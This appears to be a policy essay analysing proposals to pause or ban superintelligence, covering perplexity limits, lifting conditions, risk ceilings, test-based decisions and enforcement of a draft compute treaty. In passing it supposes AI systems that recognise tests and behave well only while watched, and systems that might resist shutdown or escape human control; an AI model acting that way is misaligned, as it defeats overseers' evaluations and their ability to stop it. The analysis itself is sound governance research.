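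The two executives suggest measuring ability by perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. A language model gives a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to every token, which can be part of a word). If the words that really came next had probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = e^(−(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ)/n)

One proposal is for companies to agree not to train a model to a perplexity below a set limit. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower scores are better. A model that gives each correct word a probability of one in five has a perplexity of 5. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who prefers a perplexity limit to a limit on computing power, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using the same computing power more efficiently. But perplexity does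 not compare models with people, so somebody would still have to decide which score was too far above human ability.

On December 4 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with his company's scores and offered to work on shared measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls the score an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. The score measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Models learn to solve science problems and write code largely in a later stage, reinforcement learning, which rewards them for good results.

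The omission matters in practice. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which did about equally well in pretraining. On a measure of general capability, o3 scored 149 and GPT-4o scored 127, and most of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A limit on perplexity would have treated the two models as the same. It would also give companies a reason to do more reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

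People could also cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a model which never uses the letter Z could be extremely capable and still have infinite perplexity, because it gives some real words a probability of zero. A company could cheat more subtly by training its model to give each word containing a Z a probability of 10^−300. If one word in a thousand contains a Z, the model's perplexity doubles, say from 5 to 10, though it handles the other 999 words as well as before. Auditors would catch this trick, but they might struggle with a company that had partly genuine reasons for changing its training method.

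Larsen and colleagues also worry about an overhang, meaning progress that companies make during a pause but do not use until it ends. Suppose models' ability normally rises by 10 points a year. Companies keep their models at the same level for two years while research continues, then catch up to the old trend in six months. The models are then 25 points above their level during the pause, as they would have been without it, but safety researchers have had six months to study the models in between instead of two and a half years.

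They support a perplexity limit anyway, preferably together with limits on research into better training methods. An overhang does harm only if faster progress later outweighs the time gained, and a prohibition that lasts, or that governments lift gradually, may never release it. This supports indefinite postponement over a short pause. The danger is a ban that holds for decades and then suddenly fails, because the overhang would have grown throughout.

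The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* starts from a simpler demand, that the US government order a temporary pause on improving frontier models. The advantage of a government order is that no company has to trust the others to pause. In early 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies had paused too. Amodei was willing to try slowing down on similar terms.

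### Where governments stand

Neither the United States nor China has adopted a prohibition. President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight, and on September 22 he told the United Nations that artificial intelligence would be renamed "super intelligence". A week later, he and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December 2026, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that six of the companies had agreed to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

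The accord's name is misleading. As the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026), an executive order directs federal agencies to use "super intelligence" for AI of every kind, without changing its legal definition. The commitments Reuters described concern oversight and don't limit what companies may build. The new usage could also make later polls and laws unclear, since Americans who say they oppose "super intelligence" might now mean chatbots.

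China's economic planning agency said on November 3 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, as the news site ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). Later that month, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, which warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The essay makes it harder to argue that Chinese officials would never discuss a halt, though it is not a policy.

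American opponents of restrictions rely heavily on that argument. Sanders accepts that avoiding the most dangerous AI requires an agreement with China, and compares such an agreement to the nuclear treaty Ronald Reagan negotiated with Mikhail Gorbachev.

### Delay until safe, or never

Supporters of a prohibition disagree about whether it should ever end. Bengio wants a delay; he thinks AI could help solve major global problems, and that "to safely advance toward superintelligence" researchers must first learn to design systems that cannot harm people, whether through misalignment or misuse. Russell also asks only for adequate safety measures. Jon Wolfsthal, a former official on the US National Security Council, says nobody should release a superintelligent system unless its developers know it cannot escape human control. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute takes a similar position,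 and its draft treaty also has no fixed end.

Other signatories of the Statement reject superintelligence itself. The actor Stephen Fry says that it would "by definition" be a power that people could neither understand nor control. The definition concerns only how capable a system is, so his conclusion also needs an argument like Yampolskiy's that control is impossible.

The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore calls building superintelligent machines immoral and "completely unnecessary", and would rather see powerful tools that cure diseases. His claim that superintelligence is unnecessary fits into Bostrom's model, in which a launch is worth less risk if medicine can bring long lives without it. The model does not cover his moral objection, which would remain even if the risk were proven to be zero.

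Sanders and Casar are harder to classify. Their bill would ban superintelligence permanently, but they justify it by saying that people cannot control these systems, which is a reason to wait until people can. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who endorsed the bill in a personal capacity, called a ban a positive change "for the foreseeable future", which sounds more like postponement.

For now, the two groups can support the same prohibition, since nobody has shown that superintelligence would be safe. If researchers produced a convincing safety case, Bengio and Russell would have a reason to let work resume, but Moore could still oppose it and try to persuade the public, whose support the Statement also requires, to do the same.

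## What must be shown before a prohibition is lifted

A safety case can end a prohibition only if the people in charge have agreed on what would convince them. The table compares five kinds of conditions for lifting a prohibition.

| Lifting condition | If the risk falls far enough | If the risk has a high floor |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists agree that it will be safe | Ends once they are convinced | Lasts unless they make a mistake |
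| The public supports it | May end early or late | May end anyway |
| Estimated risk is below a set ceiling | Ends when estimates reach the ceiling | Permanent if the floor is above the ceiling |
| The system passes tests | Ends after enough good results | Depends on which results count |
| A legislature votes for it | Can end at any time | Can end at any time |

Ideally, a condition would keep the prohibition in place while the risk is too high and lift it soon after the risk falls to an acceptable level. This is difficult because nobody can observe the risk directly. Each condition relies instead on a substitute, such as an opinion, an estimate or a test score.

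### How broad a consensus

The Statement on Superintelligence does not define its two conditions, scientific consensus and public support. To apply the first, somebody would have to decide how many scientists must agree and how small a risk they must agree on. Scher and colleagues report that in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 38 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. If a simple majority were enough and a risk below 10 percent counted as safe, the other 62 percent would already have satisfied the condition in 2023, even though nobody had shown how to align a superintelligence.

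A strict reading leads to the opposite problem. If consensus required 95 percent of researchers to put the risk below 1 percent, most would have to change their minds, because at least half gave 5 percent or more when the survey asked about extinction or permanent disempowerment. About one in twenty gave 70 percent or more, and a group that size could block the consensus for as long as it held out.

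The choice of experts matters too. Employees of AI companies know the systems best but stand to gain from a launch. Safety researchers might lose their funding if everyone agreed that they had succeeded. A panel that publishes its reasons would be more useful than a poll, because outsiders could check whether its members all relied on the same few experiments.

There is a real danger that a broad consensus in this field would rest on results that nobody has repeated. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent check of its main claim. The sample is tiny and Navaie coded it alone, but even allowing for chance, the true share of papers that cite such a check is probably below 28 percent.

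Scientists would also have to predict how people will behave. The Statement requires agreement that superintelligence "will be done safely". Knowing a safe method would not be enough, because a careless developer could skip it.

A commenter on Mowshowitz's account of the Statement doubted that any technology, from fire to cellphones, had ever met the Statement's conditions, and suspected they were an excuse to hold AI back more or less forever. Public support need not depend on how risky the technology is. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who signed the Statement, remembers hearing at OpenAI that the company had to "sell the public on AGI" so that people would let it build the technology. A successful campaign could create support without making the system any safer. People might also knowingly accept a high risk, as the old and sick have reason to do in Bostrom's model.

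### The circularity objection

Critics object that the consensus condition is circular. DebateUS's *Debating Superintelligence*, a guide for student debaters, argues that "you can't prove it's safe until you build it", while the prohibition forbids building it. The scientists might never reach consensus, because the evidence they need could come only from the system.

The policy analyst Dean Ball raised a related worry in an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces. He said he did not understand how existing research could proceed under a ban that lasts "until proven safe", and that he would have stayed silent if the Statement had said that people should never build superintelligence. This surprised Kokotajlo, who had assumed that the condition was there to win over people like Ball. But Ball has a point, because a conditional ban must not only define what it forbids, as a permanent ban would,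 but also leave room for the research that could end it.

Mowshowitz replies that proof is the wrong standard. He doubts that anyone could ever prove a superintelligence safe, but people rarely demand proof that other things are safe. They reduce a risk until it is acceptable, given what they would lose by going without. Under this standard, somebody still has to decide what level of risk is acceptable, but the theorems about undecidable programs are no obstacle, and an estimate of the risk can fall before anyone builds the system.

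Theory can sometimes settle a safety question in advance. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They could not test this safely, so they relied on calculations to dismiss the danger. They understood the relevant physics well, but nobody has a comparable theory of what goals an AI acquires in training.

Engineers also approve systems whose safety they could never establish by testing alone. Navaie cites the target for commercial aircraft of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. To be 95 percent confident of this from flights alone, engineers would need about three billion hours without a catastrophic failure, or some 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. They rely instead on a structured argument that combines tests of components with analysis of how the components could fail together.

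A safety case is a written argument that breaks the claim that a system is safe into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. Navaie thinks the evidence should be stronger when a failure would be worse or harder to reverse. But he warns against copying aviation's number, because aircraft engineers have decades of accident records and know the main ways their machines fail. Nobody has such records or knowledge for superintelligence, which might also try to hide its faults.

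Barrett and colleagues also require the people who read the safety case to understand it. They worry that AI systems will write cases that look coherent but no human understands. An official who approves a system should therefore be able to explain the argument, reason from it, predict what the system will do, challenge the case and revise it. She should also list what she does not understand and say whether it matters. They tried the method on a fictional robot company and found it workable, but have not yet tried it with real decision-makers.

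This would be a demanding condition for lifting the prohibition. A superintelligence might be safe for reasons too complicated for any official to follow, and the prohibition would then continue anyway. Accepting this seems reasonable when a mistake could be fatal, but it means the ban could become permanent even if no part of the risk were irreducible.

Requiring evidence of safety before anyone builds a superintelligence is therefore not circular, because theory, weaker systems and a safety case can all provide some. It is uncertain whether they can provide enough, so a failure to meet the requirement would be hard to interpret. If no good safety case appeared for fifty years, critics of the prohibition could say the condition was impossible to meet, while supporters could reply that the system really is too dangerous.

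### A record of success

Scher and colleagues suggest more specific conditions for ending their proposed treaty:

- a strong field of alignment research that has been solving problems successfully for years
- an established consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems
- a cautious AI project under global monitoring

They leave the details open and say that world leaders might also want solutions to unemployment, concentrated power and international instability.

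A record of success is better evidence than opinion, but it takes a long record to rule out a modest risk. If alignment methods have worked on n generations of AI in a row, Laplace's rule of succession, which assumes no other knowledge, puts the chance of failure on the next generation at 1/(n + 2). That chance is about 8 percent after ten successes and falls to 1 percent only after 98. A good explanation of why the methods work would justify more confidence than this, and an unusually large jump in ability would justify less.

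The treaty would also make such a record hard to build. Researchers could keep studying existing models, but they could not train much larger ones, so they could not show that a method keeps working from one generation to the next. The monitored project seems to answer the circularity objection by exempting one group from the ban so that it can build stronger systems under supervision.

AI could speed up the research, but Scher and colleagues doubt that this would let the pause be short. Early AGIs may not be able to solve alignment quickly, and more capable ones would be more dangerous to create. The early systems would also have to be aligned already, or controlled well enough to do useful work against their own goals. This is circular too, because people would have to solve part of the problem before they could trust the help. Scher and colleagues accept that a five-year pause might reduce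 the risk substantially, but they want to prepare for a much longer one in case five years is not enough.

Each extra condition makes the prohibition last longer. If the four conditions were independent and each had an even chance of being met within 30 years, the chance of meeting all four in that time would be about 6 percent. The real chance would be higher because progress on one condition can help with another, as when good research helps to create consensus. The social conditions are harder to defend on grounds of extinction risk. If unemployment is on the list, governments could keep a demonstrably safe superintelligence illegal because they had not worked out how people would earn a living.

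### A ceiling on risk

A numerical limit on risk avoids arguments about what "safe" means. Gan models one such limit, the AI Futures Project's idea of a cap on the chance of catastrophe per month. The model covers the period in which AI advances from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Without any safety research, the last system in Gan's scenario has a hazard of 2.82 a month, so a catastrophe would come after about 11 days on average. The ceiling for three companies together is 0.0492 a month, or just under a 5 percent chance of catastrophe each month. Research therefore has to cut the hazard 57-fold, which takes about 5.8 halvings.

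The fastest way to do this is to put all of a company's computing power into safety research. Each month then removes 21 percent of the hazard, and each halving takes 2.9 months. If h is the hazard without safety research, c the ceiling and s the fastest rate of learning, the shortest possible wait is

ln(h/c) / s = ln(57.3) / 0.236 ≈ 17.2 months

The actual wait would be longer, because the company also needs computing power to build the system. It couldn't shorten the wait much by doing more safety research. In the model, raising safety's share of computing power from 5 to 100 percent makes learning only 2.7 times as fast.

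The length of the wait depends heavily on how productive safety research is. Gan derived the rate of productivity from a guess by the AI Futures Project that a strict safety regime would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. The table shows the shortest wait at lower rates. The last column applies the same formula to a stricter ceiling of a 1 percent chance of catastrophe a year.

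| Productivity of safety research | Shortest wait, Gan's ceiling | Shortest wait, 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| As in the scenario | 1.4 years | 2.9 years |
| Half | 2.9 years | 5.7 years |
| A tenth | 14 years | 29 years |
| A hundredth | 143 years | 287 years |
| Zero | Never | Never |

The ceiling in the last column is nearly 60 times lower but only doubles the wait, because each month of research removes the same share of the remaining hazard. Regulators who distrusted their estimates could also add a safety margin by requiring an estimated hazard ten times below the ceiling. This would add ten months at the scenario's productivity, or eight years at a tenth of that productivity.

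Gan's ceiling is too loose to serve as a condition for lifting a prohibition, and a limit on total risk would be safer. A system that stayed at the ceiling for a year would have a 45 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Over the 30 months that development may take in the scenario, total risk could reach about 77 percent without breaching the ceiling. In Gan's simulations, a company that spends its first months only on safety research and then resumes development can satisfy the ceiling with a total risk of 2 to 8 percent at the scenario's productivity, because its hazard is far below the ceiling most of the time.

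Gan's model has no risk floor, but it is easy to add one by letting research remove only the part of the hazard above the floor. A floor of 0.04 a month raises the shortest wait under Gan's ceiling from 17 months to 24, and a floor of 0.048 raises it to 33. If the floor is above 0.0492, no amount of research is enough and the ceiling becomes a permanent ban. The regulators might not notice for years, since the hazard would fall quickly at first in all three cases. Tightening the ceiling adds little delay if there is no floor, but it makes a permanent ban more likely if there is one.

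Gan adds a deadline to the ceiling because a rival might overtake a company that waits too long. If research is less than 57 percent as productive as in the scenario, no strategy can meet both. Indefinite postponement drops the deadline, so it can meet any ceiling above the floor no matter how slow research is, provided the rivals also wait.

The formula also assumes that knowledge gained on weak systems protects people fully from stronger ones. Gan finds that if half of a company's safety knowledge becomes useless as its models improve, starting with a year of safety research works only if that research is nearly twice as productive. A prohibition that restricts researchers to weak systems for decades would be especially vulnerable to this loss.

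### Deciding by test results

Bostrom extends his multiphase model by letting people test the system before they launch it. The planner does not know the first AGI's launch risk, but thinks it is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent. Safety work then lowers the risk, and she runs a test each time it has fallen by another 20 percent of its value. The system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk.

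Her best plan is now a policy that specifies, for every possible series of test results, whether to launch or keep working, so she can no longer choose a launch date in advance. Before any test, her average estimate of the risk is 50 percent. Ignoring the safety work between tests, one pass lowers it to 20 percent, three passes in a row lower it to 9 percent, and one failure raises it to 80 percent. She launches early if the system keeps passing and waits longer if it keeps failing.

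This suits a prohibition better than a fixed date does, because the planner can wait forever if the risk stays high and still launch if it can be made low. The planner in the earlier example is 90 percent sure that the risk cannot fall below 99 percent and sees a 10 percent chance that it has no floor. If she has to act on the average of these two cases, people can expect about 80 more years of life. If a perfect test told her in time which case she was in, she would launch only if there were no floor, and people could expect 93 more years.

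Real tests would be much less informative. Bostrom notes that the tests in his model usually cannot distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. A planner would need about 130 tests of an unchanged system to tell the two apart with 95 percent confidence, but lowering the risk from 99 to 1 percent triggers only about 20 tests. Someone who would accept a 10 percent risk but refuse a 20 percent one therefore cannot rely on these tests to decide whether to proceed.

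A simple pass mark can also lead officials to lift a prohibition because of luck. If they test a system once a month and lift the ban after ten passes in a row, an unsafe system could eventually reach ten by chance.

| Actual risk, which never falls | Chance of passing the first ten tests | Average wait for ten passes in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 19 months |
| 20% | 11% | 3.5 years |
| 40% | 0.6% | 34 years |
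| 80% | 0.00001% | a million years |

With a floor of 40 percent, this rule would probably allow a launch within a human lifetime, even though nothing had become safer. By then the system would typically have failed more than 150 tests. Officials can avoid this mistake by judging the whole record instead of the latest run of results.

Testing does not help if the system recognises the tests and behaves well only while they last. Bostrom's tests also cannot be run until an AGI exists. If a prohibition stops work before then, officials can test only weaker systems, and the results may not apply to more capable ones.

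### How a temporary ban becomes permanent

A prohibition can outlast its reasons even if officials mean to end it. Bostrom compares them to a swimmer who has decided to go in but hesitates at the edge of the cold water. People often give the immediate future far more weight than anything later, so they postpone the launch when its date arrives, then postpone it again on the next date.

Suppose a launch would bring danger and disruption worth 10 points in the year it happens, and benefits worth 16 points in later years. A committee gives half weight to everything after the current year. Launching now scores 8 − 10 = −2, so the committee refuses. Launching next year scores (16 − 10) / 2 = 3, so it schedules the launch for then. The scores are the same every year, so the committee keeps postponing the launch to the following year and never carries it out.

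Bostrom's other example works even if everyone is consistent. Suppose the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, so they prefer to wait for decades. By the time those decades have passed, a new group has replaced them and has its own reasons to wait.

In his basic model, though, this turnover is not enough to cause endless delay. If the risk falls by 5 percent of its value each year, officials with 40 years left to live would launch once it reached 32 percent, regardless of which decade they served in. Those who expected to live another 100 years would wait until it reached 15 percent, and those who expected 200 would wait until it reached 8 percent. If the risk started at 80 percent, the launch would come in year 18 for officials with 40 years left, year 32 for those with 100, and year 46 for those with 200.

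Planners who repeat the calculation each year will eventually launch if the risk falls on schedule, but they may never launch if the expected progress doesn't come. In the table, planners expect the risk to fall by 5 percent a year, but in the last two columns they discover new problems as fast as they solve old ones.

| Year | Risk, progress as expected | Remaining wait | Risk, no progress | Remaining wait |
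|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 18 years | 80% | 18 years |
| 5 | 62% | 13 years | 80% | 18 years |
| 10 | 48% | 8 years | 80% | 18 years |
| 18 | 32% | launch now | 80% | 18 years |

Planners who learned from this record would stop expecting 5 percent a year. If they want to maximise the life expectancy of people now alive, then under Bostrom's basic model they should launch at once, despite an 80 percent risk, because waiting no longer helps. If they refuse any risk above a fixed ceiling, they should admit that the ban may be permanent. Rescheduling every 18 years lets them avoid both conclusions.

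Bostrom expects competition to prevent most procrastination of this kind, since somebody else would launch first. He worries more about a single dominant power or an international body with wide discretion. A tightly enforced global ban would stop development everywhere, so no outside competitor would force a decision. He also thinks a ban is more likely to become permanent if it grows out of a popular movement that stigmatises superintelligence than if officials adopt it for practical reasons. He says rules that allow a launch once a system meets safety standards might be better in theory, but it would be hard to write the standards precisely enough.

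A permanent ban on superintelligence is a failure only if the risk could have become acceptable. If the lowest achievable risk is still too high, a ban that never ends is working as intended. But it is hard to tell from outside whether a ban remains in place because of good evidence or out of habit.

### Scheduled reviews

Regular reviews would help people tell the difference. At each review, officials could publish their estimate of the risk, compare it with their last prediction, and say what evidence would change their decision. If progress fell short at several reviews in a row, they would have to explain why they still expected it. Writing the criteria down in advance would make it harder to demand more whenever researchers came close to meeting them.

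When the risk floor is high, each additional review is another chance to lift the ban by mistake. Suppose the ban should stay, but each review has a 2 percent chance of wrongly ending it. If the errors are independent, the probability that the ban ends within 50 years is 64 percent with annual reviews and 10 percent with a review every ten years. The real difference would be smaller, because reviewers who see the same evidence tend to repeat the same judgement. But if researchers do find a solution, reviewers would take six months on average to recognise it with annual reviews, and five years with ten-yearly reviews. One compromise is to schedule full reviews far apart but allow an early one when researchers submit a complete safety case.

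Officials also need a rule for what happens when they cannot agree. If the ban expires unless they renew it, a deadlock could allow a launch that most of them think too dangerous. The ban could instead continue until they end it, as in the data-centre bill that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez proposed in March, but then a deadlock could make it permanent. Anyone who fears extinction more than delay should still prefer a ban that continues by default, though someone who thinks mainly of people now alive might accept one that expires, at least once the estimated risk was fairly low.

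Governments could limit the harm from a mistaken review by lifting the ban in stages. They might permit only the monitored project that Scher and colleagues describe, let it build slightly stronger systems one at a time, and withdraw permission if a system behaved worse than predicted. This works only while people can still switch the systems off. Officials would have to decide from theory and earlier results whether to let the project build a system that might resist shutdown, because they might not be able to undo the decision afterward.

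## Whether a ban without an end date could be enforced

A condition for lifting the ban matters only if the ban lasts until someone meets it. The most detailed plan for making a ban last is the fifteen-article draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. They offer it as an example for governments to negotiate over, and call its numbers guesses.

### The draft agreement

The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and would at first be the only members of its Executive Council. Both would have to consent to every new decision, and either could veto the technical body that ran the system day to day. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all other countries to join once the two leading AI powers agree. They estimate that if the US paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the ban elsewhere, someone else would probably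 catch up within a couple of years.

The main limits concern the amount of computation in a training run, measured in operations, the single steps of arithmetic that a chip performs:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 operations.
- For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, American and Chinese inspectors must both give written approval, and developers may use only techniques from an approved list.
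- Smaller runs need no permission.
- People may keep using models that already exist, but may not train them further with more than 10^23 operations.

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a system can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

To enforce these limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Anyone whose chips have more computing power than 16 H100s, a type of AI chip made by Nvidia, would have to keep them at a declared site that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Running continuously, 16 H100s would take a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. Governments would register sites with over 10,000 H100s on the first day, those with over 1,000 by day 10, those with over 100 by day 100, and the rest within two years. New chips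 are easier to track because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced ones, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print them.

Inspectors would also check what the chips are doing. Chips have to exchange data much faster to train a model than to run a finished one, so connecting them with slow cables would let people run existing models but not train new ones.

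The coalition would first respond to violations with diplomacy and sanctions. If those failed, members could sabotage a project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. A country could leave the agreement with a year's notice, but it would have to give up its large groups of chips, and others could still use force if it tried to build superintelligence.

These powers are weakest against the US and China, the two countries that matter most. A country must give access within 24 hours once the Executive Council calls a surprise inspection, but the council has to agree unanimously, so the US or China could block an inspection of its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its intelligence agencies, as both are expected to do anyway under the draft. Threats of military force are also less credible against a nuclear power than against a small country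 that has bought chips.

### Falling compute needs

A limit on computation becomes less effective over time, because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues rely on an estimate that the number of operations needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of about 59,000 in ten years.

Suppose training a dangerous system takes 10^26 operations today. The largest training runs have probably exceeded that number, according to Bengio and colleagues. Ten years later, training the same system would take 1.7 × 10^21 operations, far below the level at which the draft requires permission. Sixteen H100s could train it in about 30 hours.

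The fall could be faster or slower. Bengio and colleagues cite a range of two- to sixfold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts it at about sixfold, with a range of 1 to 50, and at about ninefold with a method limited to the most capable models. The table shows how soon a system that needs 10^26 operations today would fall below each of the draft's limits. The first row is a hypothetical case in which restrictions on research slow progress.

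| Yearly fall in operations needed | Years until 10^24 is enough | Years until 10^22 is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2-fold | 25 | 51 |
| 3-fold | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 6-fold | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| 9-fold | 2.1 | 4.2 |

The coalition could keep lowering the limits, but inspectors would then have to find smaller and smaller groups of chips. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a possible endpoint where one consumer graphics chip is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Governments then probably couldn't control AI by controlling computation at all.

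A ban might itself slow the fall in the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that most of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 could have come from two changes, a new network design called the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both help more in larger models. If new methods help mainly in larger models, a cap on size would also reduce the benefit of later discoveries. The finding is encouraging for supporters of a ban, but it rests partly on extrapolation and covers years when AI did little of the research.

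### Restricting research

Limits on chips become less effective over time, so the draft also restricts research. It would prohibit work that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as designing better AI chips and developing methods for training a model across scattered sites. Nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited work. Research on particular uses, such as finding drugs or driving cars, could continue.

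Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They think it necessary here partly because the computation needed is steadily falling, and partly because progress sometimes comes in jumps. The transformer alone cut the operations needed about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of progress, and another such jump might leave the coalition no time to adjust its limits. Someone might also find an approach that is quite different from today's neural networks and needs far less computation, and counting chips would then be little help.

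Ideas are much easier to hide than data centres, but Scher and colleagues argue that few people can do the research. They count about 5,000 researchers at the top AI companies, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential. Governments could interview these researchers, track where they work, and offer asylum to anyone who reports a secret project. They could also pay researchers to do something else, as an international centre did for Soviet nuclear scientists after the Cold War. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 such methods, ranked by an informal judgement of their benefits and drawbacks. The list isn't evidence that the methods would catch a determined state, and Scher and colleagues concede that a handful of people with ordinary computers might escape notice.

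The reply has also become weaker since they wrote it, because AI now does some of the research. In 2025 they thought it wasn't obvious that running existing models could bring superintelligence much closer. They warned that once a model could automate much of AI development, a ban would have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it, which would be more invasive. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic suggests this point is close or has come. Watching 5,000 researchers is not enough if a hidden data centre can run thousands of copies of a model that does their job.

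Other objections concern freedom. Since 1946, American law has treated certain information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even someone who has never worked for the government. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this violates the right to free speech, because in 1979 the government dropped the case that might have settled the question. Restrictions on AI research would affect many more people, since about 70,000 attend the leading conferences. They could also hinder the alignment research that is supposed to end the ban, because people who study how training shapes a model's goals may also discover how to train it better. The draft allows exemptions for safety evaluations, but somebody would still have to decide which discoveries were safe to share.

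A ban that might last for decades would need most of these restrictions, but a pause of up to about four years could perhaps do without them if the threefold estimate is right.

### Hidden chips

The draft's numbers already need revising. Scher and colleagues set the limit at 10^24 operations because they expected models trained with that much computation to be safe with the methods of mid-2025. If the computation needed to reach a given capability has fallen threefold a year since then, 10^24 operations now achieve what about 4 × 10^24 did in August 2025. If it has fallen sixfold a year, they achieve what about 11 × 10^24 did. To be as strict as they intended, the limit would have to drop to roughly 2 × 10^23 at the slower rate or 1 × 10^23 at the faster one.

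Even a limit of 10^24 floating-point operations is only a hundredth of the computation used in the largest recent training runs, so every leading company would have to stop training new frontier models. The models they have already trained would remain. Between 50 and 100 models were above the limit by mid-2025, and anyone can download the weights of many of them, so no government can recall those.

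Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres as small as 10,000 H100s. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reaches a similar figure for sites that nobody tries to conceal, but concludes that if a government hides its chips, others cannot rule out secret sites with the computing power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. At the speeds Scher and colleagues assume, 10,000 H100s would perform 10^26 operations in 117 days, and 100,000 would do it in 12. A hidden site could therefore match the largest run described in the report by Bengio and colleagues. The chips for such a site may already be unrecorded, since Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

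Part of this problem should shrink with time. *How to Catch a GPU* is more optimistic about tracking new chips and keeping known ones where they are, because so few companies can make them. AI chips typically stay useful for only a few years, so a secret stockpile would lose its value if its owners couldn't replace it. But improvements in training methods would make inspectors' work harder over time, and if the threefold fall continued, they would easily outweigh the gains on hardware.

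*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) argues that an agreement holds only while each side still has time to respond to another's secret advance. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s would at first need almost four months for its training run. If the computation required falls to a third each year, the same site could train an equally capable model in about 35 hours four years later. Spies who might have noticed the first run would probably miss the later one.

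The same study applies its test to Plan A, an AI Futures Project proposal in which the US and China agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 when AI matches the best human experts, and resume in 2040. Safety research makes such an agreement more stable if both countries do equal amounts, because cooperation becomes more valuable and cheating less tempting. The study also gives a longer estimate than Scher and colleagues of how long a country could pause alone without losing its lead. It assumes that a rival six months behind gets 81 percent of its progress from advances that spread from elsewhere. Once the leader pauses and stops contributing advances, the rival takes 12 months to catch up.

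Researchers from the United States and China are working on how to verify compliance. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) draws on past cooperation between the two governments and argues that verification would give each more confidence that the other was keeping its promises. That makes a limited agreement easier to imagine, though inspectors would have a much harder job under a ban lasting decades.

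Scher and colleagues think their proposed agreement would have been technically sufficient in 2025, but they do not promise that it would last. They say it could fail for many reasons, including secret state projects and countries that never join. World leaders might then have to weigh the danger of a covert project against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

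### When a leaky ban is still worth having

Nobody knows how likely a ban is to fail in a given year, but suppose for illustration that the chance is a steady 5 percent. The ban would then last 20 years on average, with about a 60 percent chance of surviving ten years and an 8 percent chance of surviving fifty. A government that chose "never" would in effect be choosing a launch at an unknown date by whoever broke the ban, who is unlikely to be the most careful developer.

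We can add this to Bostrom's basic model. If s is the chance that the eventual launch succeeds, the average person alive today can expect to live

(1 + 0.05 × 1,400 × s) / (0.025 + 0.05)

years under the ban. Launching now gives her 1,400 years multiplied by the chance of success today. The table shows how low the risk of the later launch must be for the ban to be the better choice. The last column uses Binder's model for humanity as a whole, with a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year.

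| Risk of launching now | People alive now: later risk must be below | Humanity as a whole: later risk must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94% | 94.9% |
| 80% | 71% | 79.6% |
| 50% | 26% | 49% |

A ban that eventually fails benefits people alive now only if it greatly lowers the eventual risk from superintelligence, because a third of them would die of other causes before it failed. Someone who cares about humanity's long-term survival should accept the ban if it lowers that risk even slightly. By either standard, a ban is worse than none if its only effect is that a more reckless developer launches superintelligence.

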